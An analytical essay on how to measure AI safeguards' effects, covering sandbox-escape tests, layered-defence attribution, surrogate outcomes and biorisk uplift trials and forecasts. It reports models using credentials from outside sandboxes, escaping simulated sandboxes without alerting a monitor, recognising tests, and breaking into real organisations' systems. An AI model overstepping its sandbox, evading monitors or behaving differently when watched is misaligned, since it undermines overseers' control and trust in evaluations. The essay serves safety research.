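Developers often present a new model's better safety scores as progress, and sometimes the improvement is large. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39 percent of test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach, and Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandboxes in this test.

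Suppose Anthropic had spent $4 million between the two models on training Claude to respect such limits. The training's effect could be smaller than the full fall of 35.9 percentage points, or about nine points per million dollars, because Mythos 5.2 is also better at coding and reasoning than its immediate predecessor, Mythos 5.1. A model that codes better may be able to finish the task without looking outside the sandbox, and one that more readily recognizes a test may behave better only in tests.

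Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models improved. Its researchers think training examples and exercises about respecting boundaries may have helped, along with factors they have yet to identify, according to a Chinese news report on Siren, Anthropic's sandbox test (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

The size of the improvement also depends on what the tester counts. 杨 distinguishes trying to reach something outside the sandbox, using it, and using it without reasonable authorization. On the last and strictest measure, the rate was 25.8 percent for Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios.

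Siren also allowed a much cleaner comparison. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested measures that a company can add when it deploys a model. One was an instruction that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. 杨 reports that this instruction cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 percent. The researchers can credit the instruction with the difference because they could run the same model through the same scenarios with and without it.

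Combining the instruction with a way for models to report security flaws and an automatic check on each action reduced unauthorized use to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. The rate fell by 25.7 percentage points for Mythos 5 but by at most 1.6 points for the newest models, whose rates were already low. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

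Models can also become more able to cause trouble even as they misbehave less often. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes an experiment in which AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs. The 3.1 percent figure reflects how readily the model leaves a sandbox during a routine task, but the risk also depends on what it can do when it tries.

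### Models that recognize a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which Anthropic took during its audits using tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools connected a model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

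Test recognition can distort an estimate of a safeguard's effect. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 2 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, testers measure a rate of 11 percent. The company then pays for new safety training that doesn't change either rate, but the next model recognizes 90 percent of tests, so testers measure 3.8 percent. The training appears to have cut misbehaviour by about two thirds, although customers would still see a rate of 20 percent.

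The problem is smaller when testers compare two versions that recognize tests equally often, as they might when only an instruction or a classifier changes. It is worst for successive models and for training methods that could teach a model to recognize tests. Testers can estimate the problem's effect by randomly making some scenarios more realistic than others and checking whether behaviour gets worse as realism increases.

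### Companies that grade their own safeguards

Most of the measurements above come from companies assessing their own work. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, comes entirely from researchers at Anthropic, and the company chose the dangerous questions, the definition of a vulnerability and the size of the bounty. Such choices can affect a result even when everyone is honest. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining classifiers using the same test data on which they reported the combination's performance, which tends to overstate that performance. The bias was probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination.

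Interpreting the test results also involves judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about each new model and then decides largely by feel whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good, but disputes one about the risks of AI acting autonomously.

Outside scrutiny can reveal what a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found transcripts the search had missed, and a fourth case, while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

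A company could make its experiments more credible by publishing the outcome it will measure, the sample size and the method of analysis before it starts, and by having someone else assign cases to the control group. It could also pay for an audit. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside auditor's examination of the company's claims about how it produces its figures on content enforcement. But Meta's management was responsible for writing the rules, labelling the content that broke them and defining the metrics, and the auditor gave no opinion on an appendix describing how Meta calculated the metrics. An audit with the same limits could confirm that an AI company had counted blocked attacks correctly without showing that blocking them prevented any harm.

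## Dividing the reduction among safeguards that overlap

A test that withholds one safeguard measures what that safeguard adds to the others running at the time. The result could be very different if the other safeguards changed, so a company can't test its safeguards one by one and add up the results.

Suppose layer A stops 90 percent of attacks and layer B stops 80 percent. If they work independently, B also stops 80 percent of the attacks that get past A, so 2 percent get past both (10 percent × 20 percent). If a company adds A first, A stops 90 of every 100 attacks and B stops 8 of the other 10. If it adds B first, B stops 80 and A stops 18 of the other 20. The total is 98 either way, but the order determines whether A is credited with 90 or 18, and B with 8 or 80.

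A layer's first-added effect is what it achieves alone, and its last-added effect is what it adds once all the others are in place. The two layers overlap on 72 of the 100 attacks, which either layer would stop alone. Adding the first-added effects together counts those attacks twice and gives 170. The last-added effects exclude them, so they sum to 26.

The Shapley value, which some advertisers use to divide credit, averages a layer's added effect over every possible order. With n layers, the value for layer i is

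φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of layers that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of layers in it, v(S) is the share of attacks it stops, and the sum covers every such set. Two layers have only two orders, so A gets (90 + 18) ÷ 2 = 54 points and B gets (80 + 8) ÷ 2 = 44, which sum to 98.

Now suppose B still stops 80 percent of all attacks but only half of those that get past A. Then 5 percent get past both.

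| Case | Effect | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 98 stopped | First-added | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| | Last-added | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| | Shapley value | 54 | 44 | 98 |
| Shared weaknesses, 95 stopped | First-added | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| | Last-added | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| | Shapley value | 52.5 | 42.5 | 95 |

Two and a half times as many attacks now succeed. B's last-added effect falls by more than a third, but its Shapley value falls by only about 3 percent.

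### Why layers fail together

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several components. A glossary from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of bad fuel oil stopping two emergency generators. Two AI classifiers could fail together if neither could read requests written in an unusual code.

Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much it can matter whether safeguards fail together. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded, from theoretical analysis and not measurement,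 that the techniques share many of these weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers facing the same attacks:

share getting past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the example with shared weaknesses, 0.05 = 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so ρ is 0.25. Even this modest correlation more than doubles the number of successful attacks.

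A weaker layer can therefore be the better investment. If layer C stops only 60 percent of attacks but works independently of A, adding it to A stops another 6 attacks in 100, compared with 5 for B. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions from existing ones, even if they fail more often.

To find shared weaknesses, a tester can run the same attacks through both layers and record each layer's verdict, even when the other has already blocked the attack. Ordinary logs may lack this information, because a request blocked by the first layer may never reach the second. With 1,000 attacks, the tester would expect about 20 to get past both layers if the layers fail independently, or 50 if they have the shared weaknesses above. With 100 attacks, the expected numbers are 2 and 5, and random variation could easily obscure the difference.

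This test uses fixed attacks, but real attackers adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish it from two other tests, and none of the three can replace another. Testers can tailor attacks to each layer separately, which shows whether the same harmful requests can get past each one. But the wording that defeats A may not defeat B, so the results don't show how often both would fail on a single prompt. Testers can also attack all the layers together, which shows what the company actually faces.

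Alotaibi and Ahmed tried all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected open-weight model. When they tailored attacks to each safeguard, many of the same harmful requests succeeded against several of them. But two separate runs of one attack against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the correlation between two safeguards doesn't by itself show that they share a weakness.

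Predicting the full set's performance from each safeguard's separate results made the set look better than it was. The predictions underestimated how often attacks succeeded in every comparison precise enough to judge, and put refusals of harmless requests at 60 percent when the full set refused 83 percent. The strongest safeguard, a guard model that screens prompts and responses, cut one attack's success rate from 74 to 3 percent. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded against it 19 percent of the time, so a safeguard's effect depends on the attacker even when it is the first one added.

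### What switching off a layer means

To measure a layer's last-added effect, testers usually switch the layer off, but they must also decide what happens to the requests it would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied this problem in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, using BARBICAN, their research group's system for screening what passes between an AI agent and outside tools. Switching off one stage, a classifier that judges borderline inputs, changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how the researchers defined "off".

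They then left the stage running but replaced its verdict with a fixed answer. This showed that its verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, because other rules already block most borderline inputs. All 152 inputs were attacks, so a better classifier could not have let through any more legitimate requests. Repairing a fault in the stage or replacing it with a much stronger classifier made little difference. A company could run this cheap test before paying to improve a layer.

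The AI model is also a layer, because its training makes it refuse some requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the share of a protected system's refusals that came from the guardrail around the model. The share was 41 to 45 percent in a setting where the guardrail could read what the attacker sent. Like multi-touch attribution in advertising, this figure divides credit but doesn't show what would have happened without the guardrail. The model might have refused many of the same requests on its own.

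### Importance measures from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use several measures of how much a component matters to a plant's risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined two of them in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk rises above normal if a component fails, which helps engineers decide what to maintain most carefully. Risk reduction worth measures how much the risk would fall if the component were perfect, which helps them decide what to improve. The table adds two more measures from the NRC's glossary and applies all four to the independent layers.

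| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk achievement worth | Risk with the layer failed ÷ normal risk | 20% ÷ 2% = 10 | 10% ÷ 2% = 5 |
| Risk reduction worth | Normal risk ÷ risk with the layer perfect | Infinite | Infinite |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | Share of normal risk that a perfect layer would remove | 100% | 100% |
| Birnbaum importance | Change in risk per unit change in the layer's failure probability | 0.2 | 0.1 |

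Risk reduction worth and Fussell–Vesely importance can't distinguish A from B, because making either layer perfect would stop every attack. Both layers therefore have infinite risk reduction worth and a Fussell–Vesely importance of 100 percent. The first value becomes finite and the second falls below 100 percent if some attacks can avoid both layers, for example by using a stolen copy of the model. Birnbaum importance is more useful for deciding what to improve, because it measures the effect of a small change in each layer's failure rate. Cutting A's failure rate by one percentage point stops 0.2 more attacks per 100, while the same improvement to B stops 0.1 more.

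Risk achievement worth contains the same information as the last-added effect but expresses it as a ratio, which can mislead. The shared weaknesses above raise the normal risk, which is the ratio's denominator, from 2 to 5 percent, so the ratio falls from 10 to 4 for A and from 5 to 2 for B. Each layer looks less critical even though the system has become less safe.

The ratio can, however, show that a company relies too heavily on one layer. *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* (Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta, 2018) shows that the ratio can't exceed one divided by the layer's failure probability, so an unreliable layer can never have a very high score. Suppose a company has only layer A, which fails 10 percent of the time. It can halve its risk either by cutting A's failure rate to 5 percent or by adding an independent backup that fails half the time. The first option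 doubles A's risk achievement worth from 10 to 20, while the second leaves it at 10. If A later stopped working altogether, every attack would succeed under the first option and half under the second.

Removing several components can be unsafe even if each has a low score. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC, points out that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. It adds that the scores depend on the quality of the risk model and that the cut-offs for calling a component important are somewhat arbitrary.

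### The dispute over Shapley values

A company deciding whether to keep B needs to know B's last-added effect. In the independent case, removing B while keeping A would let through 8 more attacks in every 100, no matter how much credit B gets for attacks that A would also have stopped.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that counterfactual effects are a poor way to divide credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had. Each therefore has a counterfactual effect of zero, although together they achieved something. Shapley values give each half the credit. They always sum to the total, give equal contributors equal credit, and don't depend on who came first. A safety team that shares credit this way can't claim more by presenting its layer as the last one added, and the company won't count the same blocked attack twice.

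But this credit depends on how the analyst groups the contributors, as Sempere acknowledges. Suppose A consists of logging conversations and having people read the logs, neither of which works without the other. If the analyst counts logging and reading as separate contributors, each gets 21 points and B's share rises from 44 to 56, although the safeguards haven't changed.

Shapley values can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong set of layers. Suppose the company can afford two of three equally expensive options: layer A, a copy of A that stops the same attacks, and layer C, which stops 60 percent of attacks independently of A. The Shapley values are 36 for A, 36 for the copy and 24 for C. Choosing A and its copy, which have the highest values, would stop 90 percent of attacks, while choosing A and C would stop 96 percent. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026), which calculates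 Shapley values for attacks used in building defences, therefore treats ranking individual attacks and selecting the best group as separate problems.

The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values with a different example. Three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of developing a vaccine. If the other two are sure to try, the third raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only 12.5 percentage points, from 75 to 87.5 percent. If every team used that figure to decide whether to try, all three might decide against a project well worth doing.

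One commenter replied with an example in which success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net benefit is 2 units with one team, 2 with two and 1 with three. The third team should drop out, because it adds only 12.5 points, worth 1 unit. But each team's Shapley value is 29.2 points, worth 2.33 units, so if all three compared that with their costs, they would all carry on. They would do better to agree that one should drop out and then recalculate. With two teams left, each adds 25 points, worth 2 units, which equals its cost.

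The post's author argued that other people's decisions are rarely fixed, because they respond to what each team does. The author eventually conceded that Shapley values are the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, but still thought that advice to "just model counterfactuals better" didn't explain how separate groups should cooperate. That problem is much smaller inside a company that controls all its safeguards, because it can remove one, measure the others again, and then decide about the next. If two safeguards each have a small last-added effect, the company should not remove both at once, since they may be substitutes.

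### Testing without trying every combination

To calculate exact Shapley values, a company has to know how well every combination of its safeguards works. A set of n safeguards has 2ⁿ combinations, which is 128 for seven safeguards and more than a million for twenty. Of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, only one came with tests of all its combinations.

If the set of attacks is fixed and each layer only gives a verdict without altering the request, the tester can record every layer's verdicts once and work out what each combination would have blocked, instead of testing each combination separately. This doesn't work for adaptive attackers, who would write different attacks for each combination.

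A fractional factorial design tests a planned selection of combinations, so that each safeguard is on in half of the tests and off in the other half. Suppose the company has independent layers A and B and a third layer, D, which does nothing. Instead of all eight combinations, it tests four:

| Layers on | Attacks stopped | Attacks getting through |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 90% | 10% |
| B only | 80% | 20% |
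| D only | 0% | 100% |
| A, B and D | 98% | 2% |

The safeguards stop an average of 49 percent of attacks in the tests with D on and 85 percent in the tests with D off. D therefore appears to let through another 36 attacks in every 100, although it has no effect. The difference comes from the overlap between A and B, which this design counts as an effect of D.

The analyst can avoid this error by comparing the logarithms of the shares of attacks that get through. If the layers are independent, their shares multiply, so the logarithms add and D's estimated effect is zero. Shared weaknesses would still distort the result, and the method needs an adjustment if a combination stops every attack. For seven safeguards, an eight-test design can estimate each one's separate effect only if the overlaps are negligible. A 64-test design can also estimate the overlap between every pair if overlaps among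 larger groups are small.

The tester can also add the safeguards one at a time in a random order, record how much each addition helps, and average the results over many such orders. For twenty safeguards, 100 random orders require testing at most 1,902 combinations. The average is less precise than a full calculation. If a safeguard adds 90 points in half of all orders and 18 in the rest, its estimated Shapley value from 100 orders has a standard error of about 3.6 points, even if every test is perfectly accurate.

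A developer can also reduce the number of combinations by testing some safeguards separately, as Clymer and colleagues do with account bans. Attackers in the main test keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received counts against them, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. For each set of identity checks, the developer has to measure only once how long it takes to open a new account. Clymer and colleagues also suggest separately testing how quickly developers fix newly discovered weaknesses.

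This approach accounts for at least one important connection between the safeguards. Suppose a replacement account takes three days to get, and a better classifier raises the number of bans an attacker would receive from ten to fourteen. The four extra bans delay the attacker by another 12 days. The company should count that delay in the classifier's last-added effect only while the company keeps banning accounts.

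## Converting test results into a change in catastrophic risk

Blocking more attacks is useful to the extent that it makes serious harm less likely. Analysts cannot directly measure that reduction in risk for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to rely on a surrogate outcome, which is something they can measure in its place. Doctors and economists have long used surrogates because deaths and lifetime earnings take years to observe, and they have learned how surrogates can mislead.

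### Surrogates in medicine and economics

After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,498 such patients either one of two drugs or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

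In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a good surrogate has to meet:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once an analyst knows a patient's surrogate (S), learning which treatment (Z) the patient received should not change the prediction of the true outcome (Y). The heart drugs failed this test because they could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms. Statisticians call it a "surrogate paradox" when a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes but makes the true outcome worse.

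A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so economists combine several. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) use two datasets in *The Surrogate Index*. One is from an experiment and records the treatment and the short-term surrogates, and the other records the same surrogates and the long-term outcome. They use the second dataset to estimate how the surrogates predict the outcome, predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in the treatment and control groups. For a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

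The method requires a fair experiment and a set of surrogates that together meet Prentice's condition. The surrogates must also predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. A relationship learned from one decade's workers may not hold for the next decade's, and AI systems change much faster than labour markets.

### Safety tests as surrogates

Prentice's condition, applied to AI, implies that two safeguards with the same test score leave the same amount of risk. This condition failed in Anthropic's blackmail experiments, where two kinds of training reached the same test score but only one reduced misbehaviour in broader audits.

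A safeguard can also produce a version of the surrogate paradox. Suppose only vetted customers can use a model, and 20 of the 100 attacks they attempt each month succeed. A new classifier lowers the success rate to 5 percent. The company then decides the model is safe enough to release to everyone, and attempts rise to 1,000 a month. Successful attacks rise from 20 to 50 a month, even though the classifier works as well as the tests showed.

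Some safety scores may mostly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' safety scores with a single measure of capability, derived statistically from the models' results on ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety scores, including some for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, correlated strongly with capability. Safety scores for dangerous knowledge fell as capability rose, because more capable models know more that could be misused.

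When a safety test score rises with capability, a funder can easily pay for an improvement that would have happened anyway. Suppose a new, more capable generation of models typically scores 80 on a safety test, up from 70 for the previous one. If a company spends $4 million on safety training and its new model scores 82, the training probably added about two points, not twelve. The other ten points may overstate the real gain in safety, because more capable models are better at recognizing tests.

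### The Active Site trial

Companies often use tests of biological knowledge as a proxy for the risk that AI will help someone cause an epidemic. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 language models on eight of these tests. The best score on a difficult virology test more than quadrupled between models released in late 2022 and those released by April 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on that test.

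These scores don't show whether a novice with o3 could do the work in a laboratory. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the research on AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a much larger experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

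The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without scientific instruction, on tasks that resemble the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

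The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy. Four people in the language-model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. For the difference between the two rates, a standard calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points lower with the models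 to 7 points higher.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The language-model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

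The participants' conversations with the models help explain why high test scores didn't lead to more success. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show technique in a way that text can't.

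The language-model group could initially use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The model that had outscored virologists was available throughout the trial, and its test score was a poor guide to how much it would help novices.

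All these models are now old. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. In its 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario when they had the model, and 0.37 when they had only the internet. These scores are for written plans, so they don't show whether novices would now do better in a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues note that newer biology systems make fewer of the DNA sequence errors that held their participants back. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials.

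The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the uplift that a safeguard might remove, not a safeguard's effect. A later trial could add a third group using models that have the safeguard. If unprotected models raised success to 25 percent and the safeguard brought it back to 5 percent, a trial with about 50 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If unprotected models raised success only to 10 percent, each group would need more than 400 people.

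### From laboratory success to outbreak risk

A laboratory trial with human participants is a better surrogate than a written test, but researchers still have to link its result to the probability of an epidemic. A surrogate index would estimate that link from past cases. There have been no AI-enabled epidemics, so researchers have asked people for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event happens.

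In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage.

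They also imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5 percent of the internet group and 25 percent of the language-model group succeeded, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3 percent.

A safeguard that undid the whole rise from 5 to 25 percent would therefore lower the annual risk by 0.4 percentage points, or one fewer outbreak every 250 years on average. If each outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the safeguard would prevent $4 billion of expected damage a year. A classifier that cost $4 million would pay for itself within a year if it undid a thousandth of the rise.

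That calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Real attackers gain as much from a model as the trial's participants, who had free access to a stocked laboratory and no reason to fear arrest.
- The safeguard leaves attackers with no other source of equally good help, including open-weight models.
- The forecasters' probabilities are roughly right.
- The forecast risk rises because of the laboratory help itself, so blocking that help would bring the risk back down.
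- The difference between two medians reflects how much a typical forecaster expects the risk to change.

The second assumption fails for most individual companies. If rivals' models are equally capable but barely protected, a classifier may prevent only a tenth of the harm it blocks. The reduction would then be 0.04 points, worth $400 million a year.

The fourth assumption is mistaken because observing a result is different from changing it. If 25 percent of novices succeeded in a 2026 trial, a forecaster would learn that AI had become better at coaching laboratory work. The forecaster might also infer that AI had become better at planning attacks or finding dangerous viruses, and raise the forecast for those reasons too. A classifier that blocked only laboratory help would leave those dangers in place, so it would reduce the risk by less than 0.4 points.

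The last assumption can fail even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people put the baseline risk at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 percent. After hearing a trial result, they put it at 0.7, 0.35 and 1.0 percent respectively. The median forecast rises by 0.4 percentage points, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. But the individual changes are 0.6, 0.05 and zero points, so the median change is only 0.05 points. Surveys that aim to value a safeguard should report how much each person's forecast changes.

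A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a safeguard is worthless. The 2025 trial could not rule out an uplift of about 7 percentage points. In the same forecasts, each extra percentage point of success between 5 and 25 percent raised the median forecast of outbreak risk by about 0.02 points, so a 7-point uplift would add 0.14 points of annual risk. By the same arithmetic as before, removing that uplift would be worth $1.4 billion a year.

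An analyst can also link test results to risk by combining separate estimates, as Righetti does in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti's model has six inputs, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. In the model, when AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to engineer a virus and avoid being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the annual risk rises only about sevenfold. The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti assumes that specialists are several times more likely to try.

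Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was that the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, compared with Righetti's 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Righetti's 90 percent range for the 1.0 percent figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so a safeguard that removed all the added risk could reduce risk by many times more or less than the central estimate.

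### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Forecasters can also estimate the effect of safeguards directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a study in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

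The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and fell to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted a package of protections. The package would therefore remove 0.85 percentage points, or about 89 percent of the added risk.

This package is much broader than one company's safeguards. AI companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the parameters of the most advanced ones private. Major economies would also have to require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders.

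Neither half of the package is easy to achieve. In some fields, open-weight models are already only months behind the best closed ones. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the US think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial DNA suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce risk meaningfully. Two decades of voluntary measures have not reached that level, and testers have shown that a determined buyer can get dangerous sequences from suppliers that screen badly or not at all.

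The fall to 0.4 percent is the combined effect of model safeguards and DNA screening, so it does not show how much either would achieve alone. Suppose model safeguards alone would lower the risk from 1.25 to 0.8 percent, and DNA screening alone would lower it to 0.6 percent. Model safeguards would then remove 0.45 percentage points if added first, but only 0.2 if added after screening. A company deciding whether to add a classifier would therefore need to know whether screening was already in place.

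The table compares the forecasts that link a test result to annual risk. The events they predict differ slightly. Righetti and the reviewers considered only epidemics caused by lone attackers or very small groups, while the other forecasts cover any outbreak or epidemic caused by humans.

| Forecast | Assumed result | Baseline risk | Risk given the result | Most that safeguards could remove (points) |
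|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices complete the core tasks with AI | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Parry and colleagues | 50% complete them | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.95 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 |
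| Righetti | AI helps another 10% of science graduates synthesize a virus, and helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.85 |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same as above | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |

The two results from the Forecasting Research Institute study are hard to reconcile. An AI system that does well on a written test may not help novices in a laboratory, whereas in the influenza scenario it helps half of them. That scenario should be more alarming, but the median expert associated it with a slightly lower risk. Differences between the questions or noise in a small sample might explain the gap, but it suggests that the experts treated a high test score as if it were real-world ability.

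A larger survey covers many more kinds of harm but gives much less detail about the safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

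They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments add no further protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The table gives the average probabilities for five risks and the approximate differences between the two scenarios.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
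|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |

These probabilities cover five years. At a constant hazard, the figures for weapons and cyberattacks imply that the annual risk falls from about 4.6 to 2.5 percent. Both numbers are far above the biosecurity experts' 0.3 percent, but the Delphi question was broader, since it included cyberattacks and counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while the biosecurity figures are medians.

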